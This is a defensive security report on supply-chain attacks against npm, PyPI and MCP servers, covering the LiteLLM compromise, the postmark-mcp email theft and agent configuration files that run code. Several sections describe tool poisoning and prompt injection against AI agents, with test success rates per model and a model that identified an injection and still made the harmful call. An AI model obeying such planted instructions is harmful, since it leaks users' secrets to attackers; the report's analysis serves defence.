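Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total and more than a million a month. That averages about 700 a month each, and download counts normally include installs as a transitive dependency, so few of these packages can have had a wide reach. GitHub blocks the reuse of a repository's name if people cloned the repository more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said the count includes only names that someone could have claimed.

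Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later. By Bloom's account, GitHub last replied on 8 July and left six later messages unanswered. GitHub announced the fix on 2 October. Smith (2026) explains in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* that a Trusted Publishing configuration now expires unless it is used to publish successfully within 48 hours of its creation. According to npm's documentation, the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity.

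GitHub's statement does not cover configurations already used to publish a release before October. If npm has not also tied those to a permanent identity, a package whose repository moved last year could still be exposed. Maintainers can avoid the uncertainty by deleting the configuration for any repository they have renamed or given up, and creating a new one.

Nobody has publicly identified a real attack that used the flaw, and Myers said it was unknown whether one had happened. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages. The incident is evidence that agents install such packages, but not that anyone had hijacked this one.

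### What a publisher can do

Publishers that still use stored tokens can set them to expire sooner. Since October 2025, new npm tokens that can publish expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most, as GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced. The default had been 30 days, with no maximum. A seven-day limit might still not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM uploads in March 2026, which came only five days after the tampering with Trivy.

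Trusted Publishing cuts the lifetime of publishing credentials to minutes. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (GitHub, 2026) describes removing long-lived credentials from the build pipeline as the most useful single step a project can take. Projects that build on CircleCI could not take this step on npm until April 2026, when npm extended Trusted Publishing to CircleCI.

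Fixed references to build tools, such as commit hashes, guard against the kind of tampering that hit Trivy. LiteLLM added zizmor to find the references it had missed. This program searches workflow files for tools without a fixed version and for places where credentials could leak. Fixed references do not protect against someone who can edit the workflow file, because that person can also edit the references.

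A project can also keep its release workflow in a separate repository. Tests run code from many contributors, while a release job needs the right to publish, and at TanStack the two shared a cache. GitHub made the attack used there harder in June 2026. It stopped less trusted workflows from changing shared caches, and its standard checkout step now refuses outsiders' code in the riskiest kinds of workflow unless the project opts out. A separate repository gives more protection, since only the few people who make releases need access to it.

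If a second person must approve each release, an attacker who controls the pipeline can't publish without that approval. npm introduced an optional version of this, staged publishing, in May 2026. The pipeline uploads the release to a waiting area, and a maintainer must approve it at npm with a second login factor. Since September, the maintainer can approve a release only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Few maintainers will read every line before they approve, but a request for a release that nobody on the team started should alert them to a possible attack.

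Approval can also require a physical device. A remote attacker may copy a token from a server, but can't use a machine in the publisher's office. But colleagues who are away from the device can't approve an urgent fix, so a busy team will be tempted to make exceptions.

An approval rule is weaker if the attacker can change it. The owners of a GitHub organisation, which is a shared account for a company's repositories, control the rules set there. With npm's staged publishing, approval happens at the registry, so someone who had taken over the GitHub organisation would also need a maintainer's npm account and second factor. Since June 2026, npm has also given its most important accounts some protection by making them read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code.

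### LiteLLM's new pipeline

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted many of these measures. The company replaced its publishing credentials and maintainer accounts, deleted about 6,000 open branches, and began automatically deleting branches once they were merged into the main one. It pinned the versions of the GitHub add-ons in its pipeline and started doing the same for its CircleCI tools.

On 30 March LiteLLM announced a rebuilt pipeline. Security scans and unit tests now ran in isolated environments, and releases had their own repository. LiteLLM moved its PyPI releases to Trusted Publishing, began signing its Docker images, and made their version tags permanent so that nobody could replace the image behind an existing tag. It planned to add attestations but had not yet done so. An authorised engineer had to start each release, and approval had to come from a special account that worked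 only from a physical device in the office.

This was a sensible answer to the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that users should be able to confirm that a release came from LiteLLM even if somebody had stolen its publishing credentials. An attacker with a stolen PyPI token would have had much more trouble, but the October attacker didn't need a stolen token.

### From an exposed key to an official release

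The October attack began with a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM added to a public repository, lite-harness, on 27 May 2026. The file contained the master key for an internal deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let agents write code and propose changes to GitHub repositories.

The company quickly noticed the change, overwrote it, and identified the exposed keys it had to revoke. Jensen and Wang, LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, acknowledge that the company never revoked the master key. Overwriting a change on GitHub removes it from the visible history, but GitHub may still show it to anyone who has the commit hash. People and automated scanners may also have already copied it, so only revoking the key would have made it useless.

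The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. The platform needed a token to propose changes, but this one belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and LiteLLM had not restricted its permissions, so the attacker gained an owner's access to every repository. GitHub issues tokens of this type after the user has passed two-factor login, so the attacker didn't face the extra login checks that GitHub normally makes before sensitive changes.

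That evening, the attacker created temporary branches in two repositories and ran workflows there that collected the secrets available to LiteLLM's pipeline, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), this took place between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. The attacker also obtained tokens for other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to model providers.

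With three people's tokens, the attacker could propose a change as one employee and approve it as another. The attacker first tried to change the release repository so that the pipeline would fetch its code from somewhere else, but the repository's tight restrictions on approvals prevented the merge.

The attacker then used the owner's token to override the release repository's protections and push the change directly between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October. The pipeline now took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm", which has no hyphen.

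A release still needed approval, but earlier that week LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the rule about the office device to publish releases and fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40, and the Docker images followed at 11:46. By 11:54 the attacker had deleted the records of the release runs. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to the registry that hosted them.

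The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. As in March, the malware stole credentials and ran whenever Python started. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. LiteLLM has not identified the attacker. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but nobody has publicly tied the October release to the group.

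### Which controls held?

| Control | What happened in October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking exposed keys | LiteLLM listed the master key for revocation but left it active | Not carried out |
| Two-factor login at GitHub | The stolen owner's token already counted as logged in | Bypassed |
| Keeping secrets out of the pipeline | The attacker's workflows could still read two maintainers' tokens | Bypassed |
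| Deleting old branches | The attacker made new ones | Bypassed |
| Fixed versions of build tools | The attacker did not need to tamper with a build tool | Not tested |
| Restricted approvals in the release repository | They blocked the first attempt; the attacker then overrode them with the owner's token | Held, then switched off by the attacker |
| Approval from the office device | LiteLLM had temporarily dropped the requirement | Switched off by LiteLLM |
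| Approval by two engineers | The attacker held both engineers' tokens | Bypassed |
| Trusted Publishing | It left no PyPI token to steal, but the release came from the permitted pipeline | Bypassed |
| Signed Docker images | The pipeline signed the malicious images | Bypassed |
| Permanent version tags | They protected older images; the attacker published a new version | Held, but did not affect the attack |

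Even if the approval rule had not been relaxed, its device requirement could not have been relied on to stop the release. The attacker's two tokens could not have replaced the office device, but Jensen and Wang admit that anyone with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule without LiteLLM's help. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to keep suspicious entries out of the audit logs. The device requirement might have delayed the attacker a little and produced another visible change to the settings.

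The same is true of most of the table. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that parts of that first account were inaccurate or incomplete, and its findings don't support the word "independent". An owner of one GitHub organisation could change the branch protections, the restricted approvals and the release rule, and PyPI accepted whatever that organisation's release workflow sent it. All of these controls therefore depended on the security of the owner's account.

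The blocked merge still forced the attacker to use the owner's token in a way that leaves clear traces, and the change to the release repository came at least half an hour before the malicious version reached PyPI. In that time, an automatic system could have stepped in if it alerted several people whenever anyone weakened a release repository's protections and paused publishing until one of them responded. The pause would have to run outside the GitHub organisation, or the owner's token could have cancelled it too.

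LiteLLM's most serious mistake was putting an owner's token in an experimental agent platform. An agent that proposes changes needs its own account, with permission to create branches in the few repositories where it works. If LiteLLM had given the agent such an account, the attacker could still have used the exposed master key to get in, and perhaps to reach secrets in those repositories' pipelines, but could not have rewritten the rules for releases.

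### What a user can check

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and since 15 November it has used keyless signing, which requires no stored key. The release workflow proves its identity with a short-lived token and receives a certificate for a single signature. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the check that LiteLLM gave its users in December. The check requires the signature to come from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository.

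Attackers can no longer steal a signing key and use it whenever they like. But if someone changed the main branch, as the attacker did in October, the workflow would produce a signature that passes the check.

Attestations have a similar weakness when a project releases from a separate repository. A standard attestation identifies the repository whose workflow ran, and in October that was LiteLLM's genuine release repository. The malicious code came from the lookalike that the workflow fetched. To reveal the substitution, the attestation would also have to list the fetched source, and the user would need a tool that compares the name exactly, because few people would notice an added hyphen.

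Checking origins is still worthwhile because stolen publishing tokens remain a common way to attack packages. The email assistant's developer can record which of its packages normally come with an attestation and from which repository. If a new release has no attestation, or one for a different repository, the developer should hold it back until the project explains the change. That check would stop an upload like the March one if the project had already been publishing attestations. For the Docker version of the gateway, the developer can verify the signature before each update and then deploy that exact image by its hash. This is safer than using a movable tag such as "latest", which pointed to the malicious image for a time in October.

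A release that passes a check of its origin should still wait out the cooldown. Version 1.107.0 would have passed, but a one-day delay would have kept it out.

A company that depends heavily on one supplier can also ask about matters that no signature covers. It can ask how many people own the supplier's GitHub organisation and whether any automated systems hold an owner's token. It can also ask whether one owner can change the release rules alone, who receives an alert if that happens, and when and why the supplier last suspended its normal approval process. In early October, LiteLLM could have described an impressive set of controls, but asking which account could switch them all off would have revealed more.

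## Connecting an MCP server

The email assistant's MCP server comes from npm, so the developer can check its name, version and publisher like those of any other package. An MCP server also brings two risks that an ordinary library doesn't. The model reads text that the server supplies, and the operator of a remote server can change its code and text without publishing a release.

### Who wrote it?

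A company's name in a package name does not show that the company wrote the package. In late 2025 Slack had no official MCP server, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), but PyPI hosted two unofficial ones, slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2. They may have been harmless, but the install command would not have shown users that Slack was not involved.

Some lookalikes are harmful from the start. *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes an npm package called mcp-server-postgres. The name of the official server for Postgres, a database program, began with its publisher's npm account name, a prefix no outsider can use. The lookalike lacked this prefix, and its install script sent details of the user's machine to an outside address. npm 12, released the following month, skips install scripts by default.

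Individuals make most MCP servers. In a study by the software company Island, reported by SecurityBrief, 84% of the packages with a known number of maintainers had only one. Among packages with an identifiable owner, 92% did not match any organisation verified by GitHub. An attacker needs to steal only one account to compromise a package with a single maintainer, though having one maintainer is not a sign of malice. A company that accepted servers only from verified organisations would have to reject most of them, including many good ones.

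Entries in online server directories can also become outdated. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) presents MCPInspect, a program that checks whether an entry's link still works and whether the GitHub account behind it still exists before anyone connects the server. If the owner has given up the account, someone else may be able to register the name and put their own code at the old address.

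### One line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software, such as receipts and password resets. Postmark had an MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published it on npm. On 15 September 2025, a developer with the npm username phanpak uploaded a copy to npm as postmark-mcp. The copy listed Jabal Torres as its author. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies Torres as the Postmark employee who created the genuine project.

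The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, counts 15 versions that worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put an outsider's address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of outgoing emails. Koi's automatic monitoring flagged the change, and the company published its findings on 25 September. The developer did not reply to Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed went on forwarding mail.

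According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 all appeared between 15 and 17 September, so the clean period lasted about two days. Anyone who installed the newest version after that got a harmful server from the start. These dates don't fit well with Koi's account, in which the attacker earned trust over time and then betrayed it, or with Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), which suggests that the attacker maintained 15 versions to look established.

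The model could not have detected the added address. The tool's inputs included a recipient, a subject and a body, but no field for a blind copy. The server's code added the address after the model called the tool, and returned only the message number, recipient and subject. Even a user who checked every email before approving it in the chat window would have seen a normal request.

Snyk published code from version 1.0.18, in which the line that sent emails to the attacker is in the tool for ordinary emails but not in the one for emails based on a template. Emails that a company sent through Postmark without the MCP server were also unaffected. Koi's statement that the attacker received "every email" is therefore slightly too broad.

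Snyk advised users to block connections to the attacker's domain. This was unlikely to stop the copies, because the user's machine contacted only Postmark, whose servers delivered them. Koi and Snyk both advised searching the email logs for the attacker's address, which was more useful.

### 15,000 emails a day?

Koi estimated that the server was sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, a figure it called a "guestimate". It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, treated those as 300 organisations, and guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

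The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads. That is compatible with Koi's weekly figure, since the package was on npm for only about ten days, but it rules out the steady flow of 1,500 new users a week that Koi's wording suggests.

The weakest step is inferring the number of organisations from the number of downloads. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 explanation of how the registry counts, lists several kinds of automated download. Build servers fetch packages, robots download every package for analysis, and mirrors, which are copies of the registry, fetch each version once. The developer of postmark-mcp released many versions in three days. If all 19 version numbers from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 reached npm, 40 mirrors and robots fetching each version once would have produced 760 downloads, nearly half the total, and about 86 would have produced all of them.

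The other assumptions also tend to raise the estimate. One organisation may download a package many times. Organisations that installed a clean version may have kept it, and the 10 to 50 daily emails would all have to be sent by an AI assistant using this tool. Nothing in the published evidence favours Koi's assumption that 20% of weekly downloads represent active organisations over an assumption of 2%. At 2%, Koi's method would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

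Koi's figure of 300 organisations is harder to check because Infosecurity Magazine gives the starting figure as 15,000 users. Twenty per cent of that would be 3,000 organisations, yet the article still reports 300. The theft certainly happened, but its scale is unknown. Postmark could probably settle the question, because the stolen copies passed through its service, but its public statement gives no count.

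### Genuine servers that become dangerous

An outsider can also compromise a genuine server. Postman, which makes tools for testing web services, publishes an MCP server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of it, 2.4.10 to 2.4.12, from the Shai-Hulud worm's attacks of November 2025. A user who had chosen the official package could still have installed the worm by updating while one of these versions was available.

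Attackers can also compromise an MCP server through its dependencies. Microsoft (2026) reports that in June 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer who could publish all the packages of Mastra, a framework for building agents. The attacker created easy-day-js, a lookalike of the popular date library dayjs, and added it as a dependency across Mastra's packages. An MCP server built with those packages could have fetched the malware even if the server's author had changed nothing.

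Other components do what their developers intended but contain a flaw that someone else can exploit. The program mcp-remote lets hosts designed for local servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it gives mcp-remote the address of the login page. A critical flaw disclosed in 2025, CVE-2025-6514, let a malicious server send a specially written address that made mcp-remote run a command on the user's machine, as Shen and colleagues explain. Remote servers normally can't run commands there, so the flaw removed one of the main advantages of using them.

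*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines two serious flaws in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git. Some of the server's tools passed their inputs to Git without checking them. An attacker who could influence the model, for instance through text in a document it read, might get it to supply an input that ran commands with the server's permissions. The server also failed to enforce a setting that was supposed to confine it to one repository. Version 2025.12.17 fixed both flaws, but a team that had pinned an earlier version to avoid malicious updates would still have had them.

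Operators were still exposing dangerous MCP servers to the internet in 2026. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested publicly reachable servers and found 687 instances of tools that ran system commands without requiring a login. An attacker who found one could run programs on the operator's machine without tricking a model or stealing a password.

The number of undiscovered flaws is harder to judge. For Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched the code of 19,000 open-source MCP projects and flagged 17,558 suspected vulnerabilities. That count comes from the first pass, before a second agent reviewed the results.

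| What went wrong | Example | Most useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The server was harmful from the start | mcp-server-postgres, 2026 | Getting the exact name from the official documentation |
| The publisher made it harmful in an update | postmark-mcp, 2025 | Comparing the code of each release with the last |
| An outsider compromised a genuine publisher or dependency | Postman's server, 2025; Mastra's packages, 2026 | A lock file and a cooldown |
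| An honest developer left an exploitable flaw | mcp-remote, 2025; servers open to the internet, 2026 | Quick security updates, required logins and narrow permissions |

### What the start command downloads

For npm packages, the start command in a host's settings is often npx, which downloads a package and runs it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if the command doesn't specify a version, npx runs whatever is on the registry that day. A user of postmark-mcp could have moved from a clean version to the harmful one by restarting the assistant.

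*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports a survey of 127 installation guides for MCP servers. Of these, 73% (about 93) told readers to run code with npx straight from a GitHub address without an integrity check, such as a comparison with a known hash.

Maloyan and Namiot do not explain how they found or selected the guides, when they collected them or how they classified the instructions. They also use the survey to rank the ways in which malicious servers reach users: lookalike names (34%), compromised suppliers (28%), social engineering (23%) and marketplaces (15%). But installation guides don't show how often attackers use each route. The survey is evidence that unsafe instructions are easy to find, but it doesn't establish that 73% of all guides contain them.

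*Scanning the Harness* (2026) provides better evidence on what developers save in their settings. It examined the configurations of coding agents and found 1,063 that included MCP servers. Of these, 260 (24.5%) named at least one package without a fixed version, after 12 of the 272 automatic matches were rejected on review. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 73%, because a command can specify a version and still lack an integrity check.

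Adding a version number to the command pins the server's version but not the versions of the packages it depends on. The email assistant's developer can pin those too by installing the server in its own folder with a lock file and configuring the host to start that copy.

None of this works for a remote server, because the operator decides which version runs. The user controls only what the server receives and what its token allows.

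### Instructions in a tool's description

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Suppose a server offers a weather tool whose description also tells the model to read a file of passwords and send the contents to a certain address, perhaps with the excuse that company rules require it. When the user asks about the weather, the model may obey and use another server's tools to read and send the file, even if the weather tool itself never runs.

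Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the most useful test so far, in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They combined 12 ways of building an agent (11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's API without a framework) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for 9,720 combinations. Each agent had a genuine server with tools for handling files and web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned text. They planted a secret in a folder and gave the agent a harmless task, then checked the agent's tool calls and the log of a web server that stood in for the attacker's.

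The tests ran from 22 to 24 July 2026 and included several models from that year. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 cases (22.9%), excluding errors and combinations that couldn't run. The success rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
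| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

"Success" here covers several outcomes. The secret reached the attacker's web server in 255 cases, or 2.8% of the total. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In most of the rest, the agent included the attacker's address in a call to a tool on the malicious MCP server, and the tool only recorded the call. A real attacker could have made that tool pass on whatever it received, so the rate of actual theft would probably be between 2.8% and 22.9%.

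An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, used 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. It found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). Shaikh and Montaruli's results don't support that as a general rule. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, so a defender has to look up results for the particular model or test it.

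The low rates for the best models may understate the risk. All 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and each test was a single request. An attacker who adapts to one model over many attempts might succeed more often. A model can also recognise an attack and carry it out anyway. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

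A resistant model also helps less when an attack doesn't depend on persuasive wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, a related system that lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description had average success rates between 0% and 59%. Two attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol averaged 94% and 100%.

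Connecting more servers increases the danger. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks from one malicious server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server connected and 78.3% when there were five. Those tests used models from 2024, so the rates are out of date. Maloyan and Namiot also found that when the host blocked all data from passing between servers, the success rate of attacks between servers fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, down from 94.2%. When the host instead asked the user before each transfer, 31.7% of these attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks, assuming users read the question.

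### Who should check the description?

None of the 11 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks. Nine of the 12 set-ups had nearly the same overall attack success rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, partly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. This rule incidentally stopped scenarios in which the malicious server copied a genuine tool's name. Other hosts could easily adopt it.

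The researchers also built a scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of the false alarms came from descriptions containing sensible instructions to use a neighbouring tool instead. Because the scanner read only descriptions, it couldn't catch attacks that arrived in a tool's results. Such a scanner is practical to use, but a clean result is little evidence that a tool is safe.

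Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, all of which rejected them. LangChain replied that its library was meant to pass on the server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.

Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a local server, which can usually read the password file without a model. It is much weaker for a remote server, whose operator may have no other way to reach the user's files. It also fails when an outsider can change a server's text but not its code.

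### When a tool changes after approval

A tool or package that becomes harmful after users have accepted it is often called a rug pull. The change may be in the server's code, as with postmark-mcp, or in the text that the model reads. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not require checking a server's identity or the integrity of its content, so a host can detect a change only if it checks for one itself.

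Hashing tool definitions is a simple way to detect changes after a user approves an MCP server. When the user approves the server, the host computes and stores a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema. It recomputes the hashes whenever it fetches the tool list. If a hash differs or a new tool appears, the host withholds that tool from the model, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

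The maintainers of an MCP development kit rejected a report about this problem. They told Shaikh and Montaruli that the protection was "host-side review of tool calls" and that an attacker would control any change notice. A malicious server can indeed withhold the notice, but a host that compares hashes doesn't need one. Reviewing calls is a poor substitute for comparing hashes, because the user sees the model's request but not the altered text that prompted it.

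Hashes do not protect against a description that was malicious when the user first approved it, or against code that changes while the description stays the same. Harmless edits also trigger approval requests, and people who see many of these tend to stop reading them. A host can reduce the burden by showing only the changed words.

The July 2026 version of the protocol should make hashing more practical. Tool lists no longer vary between connections, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so an honest server should cause fewer false alarms. The project's summary of the new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also mentions stronger authorisation and lists that clients can store, but it does not mention a required check for altered descriptions. Tools now declare templates for server-supplied interactive screens in advance so that hosts can review them before anything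 runs, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The project also plans to retire "sampling", a feature that lets a server ask the host's model to complete a prompt. Maloyan and Namiot attacked it successfully, and none of the three hosts they examined showed users that the prompt came from a server. The Agentic AI Foundation lists sampling as proposed for deprecation, with at least 12 months before removal. Until then, it is safer for users who don't need sampling to turn it off if the host allows it.

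### Approved lists and the official registry

Many companies keep a list of the MCP servers that staff may use. A list of package names stops staff from installing unapproved packages, but it allows every future version of an approved one. If each entry also specifies the publisher, exact version and hash, someone must review each update. These reviews take time, and Island argued that companies are asking their security teams to approve servers faster than the teams can review them.

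The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, a week before postmark-mcp appeared on npm. At launch, it stored descriptions of servers and pointed to packages hosted elsewhere, such as on npm. Publishers had to prove that they controlled the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. An impostor therefore could not have used Postmark's domain, but could have listed the same package under a personal GitHub account, because the registry left others to examine the code.

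Third-party directories offer even less assurance. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned tool descriptions in two of them, Smithery and Glama. A company can use any of these catalogues to find servers, but it still needs its own approval process.

For postmark-mcp, the most effective precaution was also one of the simplest.

| Precaution | Would it have caught postmark-mcp? |
|---|---|
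| Getting the server from Postmark's own documentation | Yes, before installation |
| An approved list of package names | No, if the reviewer mistook the copy for the official server |
| An approved list with publisher and exact version | Yes, if the reviewer checked the publisher with Postmark; otherwise it would only have delayed the update |
| The official registry | Only if the user insisted on an entry under Postmark's own domain |
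| A fixed version | Only for users who had fixed a version before 1.0.16 |
| A three-day cooldown | Only until 20 September, five days before Koi's warning |
| Hashed tool descriptions | No, because the theft required no change to the text |
| Approval of each email | No, because the code added the address afterwards |
| Comparing each release with the last | Yes, if the reviewer read the new line |

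Pinning the version would have protected few people from this malicious update because the clean period was so short. Someone who installed the package a week after its first release and pinned the current version would have kept using one that was already malicious.

The email assistant's developer should therefore first ask the mail provider whether it has an official server. If it doesn't, the developer can realistically read a small server's code in full or write one in-house. Postmark's server has only four tools, and the harmful line in the copy was line 231. Before connecting the server to the real mailbox, the developer can use it to send an email from a test account and check the provider's log to see who received it. A useful second test, from the Claude Code handbook, is to attempt something the account should not be able to do and confirm that the provider refuses. The handbook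 also recommends writing down how to remove the connection at both ends, because deleting a server from the host's settings leaves its mailbox token valid until someone revokes it.

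## Opening a project that carries configuration files

A developer who wants to read an MCP server's code before connecting it will often download the project and open the folder in an editor or coding agent. Opening the folder can be enough to run a stranger's commands, because editors and agents act on the configuration files inside it.

Teams store configuration files with their projects so that everyone gets the same formatting, tests and tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its project settings from a hidden folder called .claude. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out that anyone who can commit changes to a project can edit these settings, and that reviewers rarely examine them as closely as application code.

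### Six files in one commit

In June 2026, a worm called Hades, a descendant of one called Miasma, was spreading across GitHub through these configuration files. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes Miasma's attack on mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables in web applications. Within 49 seconds, the same six files appeared in this project and four others by the same maintainer. One file was a program that steals credentials, and the other five were there to start it through Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), the editors VS Code and Cursor, and npm.

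The first four rows of this table cover the worm's launch files. The last two cover kinds of setting that it did not use.

| File in the project | Trigger | Question to the user | Does the model decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up hook for Claude Code or Gemini CLI | Starting the agent in the folder | Whether to trust the folder, on the first visit | No |
| VS Code task that runs on opening | Opening the folder | Whether to trust the folder's authors, on the first visit | No |
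| npm test script | Running the tests | None | No, though an agent may choose to run the tests |
| Cursor rule, a kind of instruction file | Any conversation with the agent in that project | None about the rule itself | Yes |
| Declared MCP server | Starting the agent | Whether to allow the project's servers | No |
| Setting that changes the model provider's address | The agent's first request to the model | Whether to trust the folder | No |

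SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* reports that VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all ask whether to trust an unfamiliar folder, and that the worm's planted commands run only if the user agrees. Fogel, writing about the same commit, says that several of the commands ran "with no prompt", which fits a folder that the developer has already trusted.

### Commands that run without the model

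A hook is a command that an agent runs at a fixed moment, such as at the start of a session or after each edit. Developers use hooks to format code or to block changes to certain files, because a hook always runs a step that a model might skip. The agent program starts the command, rather than the model, and the command runs with the developer's full permissions. A start-up hook runs before the developer has typed anything.

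After the user has trusted a folder, its start-up hooks run in every later session, and since version 2.1.0 Claude Code has run them without printing anything. SafeDep identifies two cases in which Claude Code shows no trust prompt. If a developer downloads a colleague's latest changes into a folder that is already trusted, any new hook in those changes runs at the next start. Claude Code also skips the prompt when a script starts it without a user present. Fogel adds that build pipelines routinely turn such prompts off.

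At the time of SafeDep's analysis, Gemini CLI warned the user again if a hook's command changed, while Claude Code did not. Gemini CLI's approach is better because the user approved only the original command. A host should compare hashes of tool descriptions for the same reason.

VS Code tasks work in a similar way. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a malicious task file from a folder named "coding-challenge" that someone submitted to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, on 19 March 2026. The task downloaded code from GitHub and ran it in memory. For several days, no antivirus engine flagged the file. The case closely resembled campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, in which attackers pose as employers and send programmers a technical test. Job candidates have good reason to open such a project and follow its instructions.

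The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a campaign active this autumn. The campaign used several kinds of malware, including a Python loader that SafeDep found in 375 repositories, so the 7,600 figure is not a count of poisoned configuration files.

Refusing to trust a folder doesn't protect a developer who then runs the program. The commands "npm test" for JavaScript, "composer install" for PHP and "bundle" for Ruby all run code from the project without a confirmation prompt. npm 12's block on install scripts doesn't apply to a test script, which the developer starts on purpose. Microsoft (2026) found malicious projects with more than one trigger. In some, a file that looked like the jQuery library fetched the malware when the developer started the application.

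### Settings that send requests elsewhere

A project's Claude Code settings can include environment variables, one of which sets the address where the agent sends its requests. Companies use this variable to route requests through their own gateway. An attacker who changes the address receives the prompts, the source code in them and possibly the user's API key.

Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this by routing Claude Code through a program that recorded its traffic. Before they had answered the trust question, Claude Code sent several requests, each containing their full API key. A victim only had to download the project and start the agent. Anthropic's fix of 28 December 2025 holds back all requests until the user has trusted the folder. After that, Claude Code can still send the key to the wrong address.

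A stolen key may expose more than one person's account, because Anthropic lets a team share uploaded files in a workspace and any key that belongs to the workspace can reach them. Only teams that store files there face this risk. Anthropic's interface blocked downloads of files that users had uploaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu bypassed this by having Claude make a copy, which they could download. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists a severity of 5.3 out of 10 for the flaw that exposes the key and 8.7 for each of the two that let attackers run commands. For a team with confidential files in a workspace, 5.3 is probably too low.

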